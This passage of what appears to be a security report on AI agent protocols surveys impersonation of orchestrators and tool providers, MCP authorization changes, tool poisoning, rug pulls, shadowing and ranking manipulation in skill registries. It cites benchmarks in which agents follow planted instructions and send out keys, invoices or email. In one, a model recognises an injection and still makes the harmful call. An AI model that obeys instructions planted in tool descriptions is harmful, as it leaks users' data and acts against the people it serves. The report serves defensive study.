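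The judges were also less good at telling suspicious cards from malicious ones. The scoring for the altered cards counted a suspicious card as caught if the judge called it malicious, but did not count a malicious card as caught if the judge called it suspicious. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards by this measure, but gave exactly the right label to only 76.2%. The difference comes from about 125 of the 300 suspicious cards, which it labelled malicious. An operator who blocks malicious cards and sends suspicious ones to a person would therefore block many that a person should have seen.

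### False alarms when malicious cards are rare

When malicious cards are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alerts false. Suppose that 1 card in 310 is malicious, as in the survey, that all the others are honest, and that GPT-5.5's rates from the altered cards hold. Among 31,000 cards, 100 are malicious, and the judge catches 97 of them. It also flags 1.7% of the 30,900 honest cards, or about 525, which is about five honest cards for each malicious one it catches. At the 5.0% false-positive rate from the public cards, it would flag about 16 honest cards for each malicious one.

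The starting figure of 1 in 310 is uncertain because it rests on a single malicious card. A sample of this size with one such card is compatible with a true share between roughly 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 56. At the 1.7% rate, that range corresponds to between about 210 false alarms and about one for each malicious card caught. The share could also be quite different in an open registry than on ordinary company websites, because attackers go where orchestrators look for agents.

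GPT-5.5's precision of 64.1% on the public cards looks much better than 16%, despite the higher false-positive rate, because cards the annotators marked as suspicious count as correct flags there, and cards worth flagging make up 9% of the total instead of 0.3%. Someone looking only for the malicious card would have had 39 flagged cards to go through.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged card. A registry's staff could read 39 cards in a morning and share the verdicts with every orchestrator that uses the registry. An orchestrator that finds a new hotel agent halfway through a booking can't wait for a person to review its card. If it automatically rejects every flagged card, it will turn away about one in twenty honest hotel agents at the 5.0% rate, and their operators may never find out why. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite might suit an automatic filter better because it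 flagged only 2 of the 282 benign public cards, but it missed 5 of the 28 bad ones and nearly a third of the altered cards.

### What a card's text cannot reveal

The annotators labelled the cards from their text alone, and nobody tested how the 310 agents behaved. A benign label therefore means only that the annotators saw no manipulation in the wording. It does not rule out Capability Cloaking or a false promise in ordinary wording. Conversely, a card full of superlatives may belong to an excellent agent.

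Screening also misses AgentCard Spoofing when the fake card is a word-for-word copy of a real one, but a signature from a known key can help in that case. Some of the 282 benign cards could be such copies, so the survey cannot be used to test Semgrep's prediction about spoofing.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured whether judges recognised manipulative text, but not whether that text would have changed an orchestrator's decision, so some of the cards the judges missed might have had no effect. They also tested only cards fixed in advance, leaving attackers who adapt their cards over time to future work. Recall against a determined attacker could well be lower than 97%.

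Both checks also apply to only one version of the card. A registry can record a digital fingerprint of the text it screened and repeat the screening when the text changes. But an operator can replace the model, the tools or the whole agent without changing the card, and the signature and verdict would stay the same. To detect this, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose monitoring agents after they are hired to check that they behave as advertised.

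## Impersonating a mediator, orchestrator or tool provider

An attacker who poses as another hotel agent has to win business from the orchestrator, which may compare offers, but an attacker who poses as the orchestrator doesn't have to compete. The hotel agent is there to carry out orchestrators' requests, so it will look up a booking, change the dates or start a refund when asked, and it has no reason to suspect a plausible request.

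A mediator's messages are even harder to question, because each conference agent sees only its own part of the plan. A false mediator can also mislead every agent that mistakes it for the real one.

Agents treat a tool provider's results as a record of what happened, even though the provider doesn't give them orders. If a payment tool reports that a charge went through, the agent may have no other source to check that against. The provider also receives whatever the agent sends with the call, which could include a card number.

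Software usually recognises a mediator, orchestrator or tool provider by an address, a name, a session number or a line of text. An impostor can use any of these to pose as one if nobody checks who is using it.

### Forged replies to discovery requests

Before an agent can take directions from a mediator, it has to request a file containing the mediator's address from a registry or a known URL. An attacker who answers in place of the real source can put a different address in the file. The agent may then open an encrypted connection to the attacker's server and accept its certificate as valid, because the certificate matches the address in the forged file.

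In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) blame this weakness on discovery files that don't have to be signed. They compare A2A with the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and CORAL. ACP is a web-based standard whose working group had announced a merger with A2A. CORAL passes messages between agents through a central server and handles payments on a blockchain. A2A and ACP both make signatures on discovery files optional. CORAL records agents' identities on the blockchain but sends ordinary messages outside the blockchain.

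The paper argues this part from specifications and earlier literature. Its experiment on spoofing tested whether a server would admit an unknown agent, which is a different fault. The evidence on forged replies is therefore thinner than the evidence on other kinds of impersonation. But the mechanism is well known from the wider internet, where attackers have long forged replies to domain-name lookups.

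### Two providers with the same tool name

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) assess MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate their own message formats. They rate twelve weaknesses in each by scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two. They based the scores on the protocols' designs and their own judgement because there were few public deployments to learn from. ANP did best on identity because it ties each agent's identifier to cryptographic proof. MCP and Agora did worst at the stage when new components join, and A2A came in between.

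The researchers tested only one of these risks, and only in MCP. A client connected to several MCP servers collects all their tools, and two servers can offer tools with the same name. MCP has no standard way to cryptographically tie a tool to its provider.

The experimenters set up a payment assistant with two servers, one for a genuine payment provider and one for an attacker. Both offered a payment-authorisation tool with the same name. The attacker's tool returned convincing approvals and left a marker that showed it had run. The attacker could add a server to the client's list, but could not break into a computer, intercept traffic or defeat encryption. The task always called for the provider that the bank had approved. The experimenters ran 100 trials under each of seven conditions.

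| How the client chose a tool | What the experimenters varied | Trials in which the attacker's tool ran |
|---|---|---|
| First match in a fixed list of servers | Genuine server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First match in a fixed list of servers | Attacker's server listed first | 100 of 100 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the genuine server first | 0 of 100 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the attacker's server first | 100 of 100 |
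| Best match between task and description | Genuine tool's description had signs of trustworthiness | 0 of 100 |
| Best match between task and description | Attacker's description had them | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Both descriptions identical | 52 of 100 |

Most of these numbers follow from the rules. A client that always takes the first match will run the attacker's tool whenever that tool comes first, so the 100 trials just repeat the same result. The 52 is about what a coin toss between two identical tools would give. In the last three conditions, a scoring formula meant to resemble an agent made the choice, so the results don't show how often a language model would choose wrongly. An average over the seven conditions wouldn't be meaningful either, because the experimenters decided how many conditions favoured the attacker.

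The test does show that a client can follow its own rule correctly and still send a payment request to the wrong company. The user had specified an approved provider, but a tool's name and description could not prove which provider was behind it. Anbiaee and colleagues note that server names have the same problem, because no central registry prevents a newcomer from choosing a name close to a well-known one. They propose making the provider part of a tool's identity and checking it with certificates or signatures. A company that uses only a few servers could take a simpler approach by hard-coding the payment server in the client and having the client ignore payment tools from any other server.

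### A gateway that does not check the caller

Louck and colleagues found that CORAL's official server can let an impostor in even when it has all the information it needs to reject it. They took the server from its public repository and attacked it with a purpose-built client in 50 trials, each with nine kinds of attack.

An agent joins a CORAL session by opening a connection and giving a session number, a secret key and its own identifier. In all 50 trials, the server admitted a caller with the right session number but the wrong key. It also admitted, every time, a caller whose invented identifier matched no member of the session. The server logged the mismatch but kept the connection open. In both cases the caller could read the session's traffic, which could include directions meant for other agents.

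All fifty attempts succeeded, which confirms that the checks were missing from this version of the software. The result does not estimate how often attackers succeed against working systems, and the researchers stress that the fault is not necessarily in the CORAL standard. The server kept the traffic of separate sessions apart in every trial. It also rejected every altered or replayed message in the test, because it accepted messages only over an open connection that it recognised. But that protection depends on the check on who may connect, which failed. The server also let the test client open 20 sessions and 20 connections in quick succession without any limit, which leaves it open to overload.

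For ACP, the researchers simulated a holiday-booking service and ran 50 trials. They had it check only some signatures because ACP makes signatures optional and they considered such lax settings common. Impersonation succeeded in several trials. The simulation also failed to detect altered and replayed messages, and it leaked made-up passport numbers. These results show what can happen when an operator leaves out a check, but not that a strictly configured ACP service would fail.

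The researchers rated A2A from published literature, without running it, and found it vulnerable on 12 of 14 points, with the other two not applicable. They gave each protocol an exposure score, counting one for a confirmed vulnerability and a half for a partial one. A2A scored 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7. This ranking is a poor basis for choosing a protocol because it compares a literature review, a deliberately weakened simulation and a real server. The paper's detailed results also mark half of CORAL's 14 entries as theoretical.

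### A message that merely claims authority

In the simplest form of impersonation, an attacker sends a message under another sender's name to a system that doesn't check who sent it. A flaw in ServiceNow, a commercial platform that large companies use for IT support and other internal work, shows how this can happen.

ServiceNow lets outside chat services and agents send requests to its AI agents. It has to check that the outside service is legitimate and identify the employee the service is acting for. The security company AppOmni found that ServiceNow had given every customer the same fixed secret for proving that a service was legitimate. AppOmni also found that ServiceNow identified the employee by email address, without requiring a password or second factor. A stranger with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore give orders to a company's AI agents as that administrator.

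Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, demonstrated that an attacker impersonating an administrator could get one agent supplied with the product to create a new administrator account. The platform identified the attacker as an administrator, so the agent carried out the request without the attacker having to trick its model with clever wording. The agent did ask for confirmation before each change, but the platform accepted that confirmation from the same attacker.

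AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and sent patches to customers who run their own (The Hacker News, 2026). It also replaced the shared credentials and removed the powerful agent from the product. The fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, confirms both the impersonation flaw and the October update. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), dates from 12 January 2026. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had exploited the flaw.

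AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, called this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but that is its own judgement. It also warns that customers can build the same weakness into their own integrations, which ServiceNow's update does not fix. AppOmni advises them to require a second factor when linking an outside identity to an employee's account, review agents before deployment, and switch off agents that nobody uses.

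### What authentication can settle

Authentication tests a claim of identity by requiring something an impostor should not have, such as a private key. An agent can detect a forged discovery reply by requiring a signature from a key it already associates with the mediator. In the payment test, the client needed to know which server belonged to the approved provider and to send the request there, regardless of the names of other tools. CORAL's server needed to compare the caller's key and identifier with its own records. ServiceNow needed proof that the owner of the email address had logged in.

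Ordinary software has to make these checks and give the model the verified sender's name. It should also enforce limits on what that sender can instruct the model to do. For example, an orchestrator working for one traveller should not be able to cancel another traveller's room, even if its identity has been verified.

### How MCP's authorization rules have changed

MCP began without any such rules. Since then, every revision has changed them, as Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, sets out:

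| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework, so each developer decides |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, a widely used standard for granting access |
| June 2025 | Clients must request each token for one particular server |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves to login services |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service a reply came from, if the reply names one, and the older registration method is deprecated |

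Under OAuth, a login service called an authorization server verifies the user's identity and issues a token, a digital pass that the client attaches to its requests. The June 2025 change limits what a dishonest tool provider can do with a token it receives. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each MCP server to reject tokens meant for another server and forbids it from passing a client's token to other services. If the hotel agent gives its token to a malicious room-search server, a payment server that follows these rules will refuse that token.

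The July 2026 change deals with confusion between login services. A client may use several, and an attacker who runs one of them may try to get the client to send it a login code or token from an honest one. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* notes that "an attacker doesn't need to break the crypto", since the attack works if the client attributes a reply to the wrong service. To prevent this, the client records which service it expects before the user logs in and checks it against the name in the reply. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires clients to keep each service's credentials separate and never use them with another.

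Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these precautions were already familiar from other uses of OAuth. They matter more for agents because one client may work with many servers that are run by different organisations and use different login services.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) acknowledges gaps in the new check. Login services should name themselves in their replies but do not yet have to. If a reply has no name and the service never announced that it would include one, the client carries on. The check also gives no protection if the client learned the expected name from an unverified source, so a forged discovery reply can undermine it.

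The July revision also removed session numbers from the protocol. According to Akamai, attackers prized these numbers because anyone who obtained one could impersonate a user who had already logged in. Developers whose servers need to remember earlier requests now have to build that feature themselves, and can make mistakes in it.

None of these rules would have changed the results of the payment test by Anbiaee and colleagues. The test's servers connected to the client locally, and MCP's authorization rules cover web connections. The client mistakenly chose the attacker's server, which could have passed every check under its own name even over the web.

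### Why older servers may lag

Authorization is still optional in MCP. A developer who built a server in early 2025 may have given it no login, and a new specification does not change that server's code. Deprecated features also stay in the protocol for at least twelve months so that existing systems keep working. Some protections work only if both sides update. When a new client connects to an old login service, the reply will often omit the service's name, and the specification allows the client to proceed anyway.

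Few sources measure the lag. Dhamsania infers from the dates that servers built in MCP's first year probably rest on outdated assumptions, but doesn't count them. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says many developers still omit the June 2025 requirements on requesting and checking tokens. Hyrax (2026) cites a survey by Astrix Security in which only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the servers run locally, because MCP advises against using its OAuth rules for local servers.

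Hyrax warns that some servers checked the user's login only when a session began. If a developer removes the session to comply with the July revision but forgets to check the login on each request, the updated server will be less secure than the old one.

### When an attacker controls the genuine mediator

All of these checks verify that a message's sender holds the right credentials. An intruder who takes over the conference's mediator also holds them, so each agent correctly concludes that the recommendation came from the mediator it was supposed to obey. Louck and colleagues make a similar point about CORAL, where a model could act on a malicious message even if the server had authenticated its delivery perfectly.

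The damage can spread beyond the component the intruder controls. Dhamsania describes an agent that treats one MCP server's output as trustworthy and carries instructions from it into later calls to other servers. Those servers receive properly authenticated requests from a known agent.

Short-lived tokens and revoked keys can cut off an intruder, but no one can revoke a key until someone notices the takeover. Before then, the best protection is to limit what even a genuine mediator may ask of the agents. The conference agents could accept the mediator's advice on which hotel to book but refuse any request for card details, which it doesn't need. They would still follow a bad hotel recommendation, because choosing hotels is the mediator's job.

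## Tool descriptions that carry instructions

The hotel company's agent lists its MCP tools before it searches for a room, and every tool's description stays in the model's context while the model plans. Suppose the company also connects a currency converter from an outside provider. The converter's description is then in the context during every booking, even for guests who pay in euros. An instruction planted there could make the model mishandle a booking even if the model never calls the converter.

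Security researchers call this tool poisoning. It resembles an instruction planted in an Agent Card, but the model has more reason to obey it, because tool descriptions normally explain how to use the tool. A legitimate description might specify a date format or require the agent to check availability before taking payment, and a model that ignored these directions would make bad bookings.

Two security companies described the attack in April 2025. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named it. The company's researchers connected Cursor, a coding assistant, to a server with a tool described as adding two numbers. When a user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent followed the planted instructions. It read a private login key and a file that can hold credentials for other services, then passed their contents to the server as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call,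 but its dialog did not show the key.

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* explains that asking for consent before a tool runs does not prevent this, because the description reaches the model earlier, when the client lists the tools. Trail of Bits wrote a description that gave a false account of the user's computer. The clients it tested, including Claude Desktop, then added a harmful command to commands they ran through other tools. Both reports show the attack is possible, but neither measured how often it works.

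### Why clients accept a hostile description

Some descriptions are malicious from the start. An attacker publishes a working server with an instruction planted in a tool description, and the hotel company installs it, perhaps from one of the public catalogues that have listed malicious entries. The attack succeeds because nobody checks the description before it reaches the model. MCP does not require clients to validate descriptions, and *ETDI* (2025) points out that the claims in them, like those on an Agent Card, come without proof.

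A description can also change after someone has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. The hotel company's staff might read the converter's description in March and find nothing wrong, and in April the provider, or an intruder on the provider's server, might replace the text. The staff approved the tool by name, but the client later fetches the description again and passes on whatever it receives. *MCP-38* (2026) traces the problem to MCP's lack of an integrity check on tool definitions, and adds that clients do not alert users to changes. A server can send a notice when its tool list changes, but an attacker who controls the server can withhold it.

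In a third kind of attack, called shadowing, one provider's tool description changes how the agent uses another provider's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent emails and to a malicious one that offered the number-adding tool. That tool's description contained a false rule about sending email. Cursor's agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

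Shadowing works because the model receives all the providers' descriptions together, and nothing limits a provider to describing its own tools. *MCPGuard* (2025) warns that a description can be written as a global rule, which the model may treat as coming from the system's developer. In the payment test by Anbiaee and colleagues, the client called the wrong company's tool. Under shadowing, the agent instead calls the right company's tool with valid credentials but gives it the wrong inputs, so checking the provider's identity doesn't reveal the attack.

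### Microsoft's account of a changed description

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a walk-through of a rug pull in a finance department. The department's agent, built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, answers analysts' questions about suppliers. It can use a database of approved suppliers, an email connector and an outside MCP server that validates bank details. The service's manager has approved the outside server, but nobody has done a separate security review.

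A developer then updates the server, changing the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description contains an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the validation request. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices and sends the invoice summary with the request. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the invoice summary to the attacker.

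Microsoft says that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it does not count the cases, name a victim or give a success rate. Its finance department example is illustrative, but useful for its detail about permissions. The agent reads the invoices with the analyst's access rights and sends them to a server that the company has approved. A list of approved addresses could have blocked the theft in Keysight's hotel demonstration, but it would not help here because the thief's server is on the list.

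### Early measurements

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test. The experimenters took 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers and used language models to help write poisoned ones. In each test, they gave the model a harmless request and inserted one poisoned tool's description into its context, next to the genuine descriptions. An attack succeeded if the model tried to use a genuine tool for the harmful action. The experimenters recorded the calls that models chose but did not check whether those calls caused harm.

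Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Attacks that tried to alter an input to a tool the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks that tried to make the model call an unrelated tool. Models rarely refused explicitly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

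The benchmark's definition of success left out some manipulation. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted this as a failure because it was not stealthy, though it might still serve a real attacker's purpose. But putting instructions in a description is not enough to make them work. When the experimenters moved instructions written for tool results into descriptions, almost none succeeded. The experimenters suggest that a tool result has more influence because it is the latest text the model has read, while a description is one entry in a long list.

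In *MCP-ITP* (January 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues studied implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Instead, the tool's description leads the agent to misuse a genuine tool that has more powerful permissions. They reused 548 MCPTox cases but had software write and refine the descriptions. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode. Across these 12 settings, the attacks succeeded about 53% of the time on average, compared with about 37% for the original descriptions.

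The highest rate, 84.2%, was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, but this figure may be unreliable. The study reports a 48.2% rate for the original descriptions on this model, while the MCPTox results for the same type of attack range from 1.2% to 6.8%. The two papers' results are much closer for the other models they both tested, so the 82.9% for o1-mini is a safer guide to how well the refined descriptions worked. The experimenters ran each setting only once.

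In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether attacks did actual damage. They ran 32 cases five times on each of eight models, then inspected the test computer for deleted files, network traffic and other traces. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents also completed more than 90% of the users' requests, so most users would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

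Liu and colleagues also compared a newly added tool with an existing tool whose description an attacker had altered. Attacks succeeded in 95.2% of trials with the altered tool and 82.8% with the new one. They attribute this to a bias in favour of familiar tools, but the two groups of descriptions also disguised the instruction differently, so the wording may explain the gap. Either way, the result gives no reason to think that an agent will notice when the description of a tool it has used before starts to include strange instructions.

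### Results on newer models

All of those experiments used models that are now old. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports a much larger test from July 2026, with 18 models, 12 frameworks and 45 attack scenarios. A framework is a software library for building agents, and the 12 include OpenAI's plain programming interface as a baseline. Each agent had access to a working server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret.

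The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that produced a verdict. In the 26 scenarios that relied directly on a tool's description, the success rate was slightly higher, at 27.2%. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued a harmful call, such as one to the attacker's address. The test server received the planted secret in 255 cases, or 2.8% of all verdicts. That figure understates the danger, because in many scenarios the attacker's tool was a dummy that recorded the call and sent nothing on.

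The choice of model made an enormous difference:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, whereas refusals were almost absent in MCPTox. In four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

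The low rates may understate the risk, because the attacks did not adapt to the model and the scenarios came from published techniques, so newer models may have seen similar text in training. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 3.6% in this test, but 70.9% in MCPTox and 90.0% in the test by Liu and colleagues. R1 may have seemed resistant here because it had trouble using the tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not check for this by measuring how well each model completed the tasks without an attack.

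Frameworks contributed little protection. In nine of the 12, the overall attack success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the researchers found no code in any of them designed to stop tool poisoning. Two others had lower rates, but only as a side effect of other behavior. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked the attack scenarios that reused a name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that its models requested.

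A smaller test in October 2026 shows that some capable models remain easy to mislead. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models against 25 types of attack on MCP systems, including two types that depend closely on poisoned descriptions. Descriptions that altered the user's inputs never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but succeeded in 67% of trials with GPT-5.5, 93% with Grok 4.3 and 100% with Gemini 3.1. Each figure comes from only five scenarios, each run three times, so the differences between models are rough.

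### Whether better instruction-following makes models easier to mislead

Wang and colleagues concluded from MCPTox that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Liu and colleagues call this the "Paradox of Capability". The best evidence for it comes from the Qwen3 models, which MCPTox tested with their reasoning mode on and off:

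| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made all of these models far more vulnerable. Size had no consistent effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the smallest and the largest did better than the 32-billion-parameter model. Other models in MCPTox also fit the claim poorly. Phi-4, a small model, had a rate of 70.2%, about twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

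Attacks sometimes fail on weak models because the models cannot carry out the attacker's plan. In COPEX, some descriptions were designed to make the model perform unnecessary calls before its real task. The two smallest models, with about three billion parameters each, never made these calls, while the seven larger models did so in 40% to 80% of trials. Liu and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3 32B failed to complete some of the multi-step instructions. A model that resists a complicated attack for this reason would also perform poorly on complicated legitimate tasks.

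The claim does not hold among models that can do the task. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, Anthropic's newer models resisted much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which concerns tools that websites offer to agents, compared two older models with three newer ones. In most of the tests that relied on a description's wording, the attacks' average success rate was lower against the newer models, for example 59% instead of 74%, and 17% instead of 35%. In the tests that required only the presence of a malicious tool, the rate stayed at or near 100%.

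"Better at following instructions" can mean that a model is better at carrying out any command it reads, which helps the attacker, or better at working out whose commands it should carry out, which helps the user. None of these studies measured the two skills separately. The results fit the view that general ability makes a model capable of being misused, and that its training largely determines whether an attacker can misuse it through a tool description.

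### Reading descriptions before use

Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full tool description, including the parts meant for the model. This would have exposed the planted text in the Cursor experiments to anyone who looked. Showing the full description is most useful when a company's staff review a new server, because they can take their time and need to review each version only once.

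Showing tool descriptions to users helps much less during ordinary work. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients in November 2025. Some displayed descriptions when the user set up a server but not when a tool ran. A traveller booking a room would never see the hotel agent's tools, and someone who did might have to read dozens of technical descriptions to find one malicious sentence.

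Software can also check tool descriptions, but five of the seven clients had no such check. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions. Six of those nine only referred the model to another tool, as good documentation often does.

Using a language model as the scanner did not clearly solve the problem. Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine tool descriptions and results before they reached the main model. Across four models, the success rate of the attack that altered users' inputs fell only from 55% to 50%, and the attack that prompted needless calls was unaffected. The scanner stopped some other attacks, but these comparisons used only five runs per model. A filter that Liu and colleagues based on Llama Guard, a safety classifier,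 reduced the success rate on GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4% and did not reduce it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers can also rewrite descriptions to get past detectors.

### Fixing the approved version

A client can guard against a changed description by storing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the version someone approved. Each time the client lists the tools, it recomputes their hashes and blocks any tool whose hash does not match until someone approves the new version. The hash also needs to cover the descriptions of the tool's inputs, because the model reads those too.

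This is the most precise of the defences, since it detects any change without having to judge what the text means. It would have stopped the theft Microsoft described before the analyst asked a question. MCP-Scan, one of several defensive products listed in *MCP-DPT* (2026), can already hold tools to a trusted version. Yet Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the 12 frameworks compared descriptions from one listing to the next.

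A hash doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when someone approved it. Like the fingerprint of an Agent Card, it also doesn't detect changes in the tool's behavior, so the currency converter could start returning false exchange rates while its description stayed the same. ETDI proposes that providers sign their tool definitions, but signatures have the same limits here as on Agent Cards.

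Pinning versions also creates work, because honest providers update their descriptions too, and each update blocks a tool until someone reviews it. If the reviewer approves updates without reading them, a malicious one will get through. Microsoft advises companies to review a changed description as carefully as a change to the agent's system prompt, which is reasonable for a payment tool but would take a lot of time for a hundred minor ones.

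### Separating tools by provider

Anbiaee and colleagues propose making the provider part of a tool's identity. This addresses duplicate names but not shadowing, because both providers' descriptions are still in the model's context, and an instruction in the converter's description can refer to the payment tool by its full name.

A stronger form of separation keeps the converter's description away from any model that handles payments. The hotel company could run the converter through a separate agent that receives an amount and sends back the result. Software between the two agents would accept only a number, so a planted instruction could not reach the main agent. The converter could still give a wrong rate, but it could not redirect a payment or collect passport details.

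Such strict limits suit tools with simple outputs, but a room search has to return hotel names, terms and reviews, and some of that text must reach the agent that makes the booking. A company can at least avoid loading tools that a task does not need. Microsoft recommends turning off the setting that gives an agent every tool on a server, so that the model reads fewer descriptions and a planted instruction has fewer tools it could exploit. None of the experiments measured how well separation protects against attacks, so the argument for it is based on how shadowing works.

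### Approval before consequential actions

Shaikh and Montaruli reported problems to four organisations that maintain agent software, and all four declined to treat them as flaws in their own products. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the protection against changed descriptions is "host-side review of tool calls". LangChain replied that its library should pass descriptions on exactly as it receives them. Microsoft, answering a report about its AutoGen framework, said its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Much of the responsibility therefore rests with whoever approves the agent's actions.

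Approval can work only if the person sees what the agent is about to do. In the first Cursor experiment, the dialog hid the stolen key. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline showed all of a call's inputs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. People also learn to click through frequent requests without reading them. Trail of Bits adds that people often turn to an assistant for work they don't know well, so they may not recognise a harmful command even when they can see all of it.

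Approval requests also usually omit the reason for the agent's action. Agno, one of the frameworks in the July 2026 test, can ask for confirmation before a tool runs, but the request does not show which description prompted the call. The analyst in Microsoft's example might well approve a request to validate a supplier's bank details, since that is a routine task. A useful dialog would have to show that the request also contains thirty unpaid invoices.

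For this reason, approval is better suited to a few serious actions than to every call. Ordinary software can use fixed rules to pick out actions such as a payment to a new recipient or a message that contains passport numbers, and show the person the actual recipient and data. It can block some sensitive transfers without asking. Agents may sometimes repair other damage. Liu and colleagues saw some DeepSeek and Claude agents notice that they had done something harmful and try to reverse it, for example by restoring a deleted file. But an agent cannot take back a guest's passport number once it has sent it, so that kind of action has to be checked beforehand.

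## Malicious entries in public tool and skill registries

Suppose an employee of the hotel company searched a public catalogue of MCP servers for a currency converter and installed the first converter in the results. Installing a server usually means running its author's code on the company's computers, so an attacker who published the converter could mislead the model and may also be able to steal data without involving it.

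### How an entry reaches an agent

Public registries offer both MCP servers and skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that a skill's name, description and instructions are in a text file called SKILL.md, and that any scripts that come with it can run with the agent's permissions. Much of the research on skills concerns ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

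In early 2026, a publisher needed only a week-old GitHub account to list an entry on ClawHub, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying autonomous agents. ClawHub listings now show results from three automated scanners: one that uses a language model, one that looks for suspicious patterns in the files, and VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus products.

People do little visible checking after that. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. Of the June listings, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Among the skills the researchers could read, 85.06% mentioned powerful actions, such as running commands or using login credentials. That share comes from simple pattern matching and does not mean the skills are dangerous, but it shows how many merit review.

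The registry's search then decides which entries people and agents see. A study of ClawHub from May 2026, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, models the ranking with this formula:

score = word match + meaning match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The word match compares the words in the search with those in the skill. The meaning match converts both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how close they are. The logarithm makes early downloads count most, so the first 579 raise a skill's score almost three times as much as the next 5,000. Other catalogues also sell visibility. MCP Servers, a directory of more than 9,800 servers that is open to public submissions, shows sponsored entries on its front page beside those marked "official".

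Once someone has installed a skill, the agent usually sees only its name and description. It loads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. An MCP server's code can run earlier, as soon as the agent's software starts the server.

### How wording alone changes search results and choices

Saha and colleagues measured how much an attacker could gain by editing only the text of SKILL.md. They took 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories, including email and travel. They did not upload any malicious skills to a public registry during the experiments.

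In the search experiment, the researchers added a short passage, about 1% of the length of an average file, to a copy of each skill. They used software to choose wording that would bring the copy's embedding closer to that of a search term such as "travel". With an OpenAI embedding model, the copy scored higher than the original in 86.14% of cases, and the average score rose by 16.4%.

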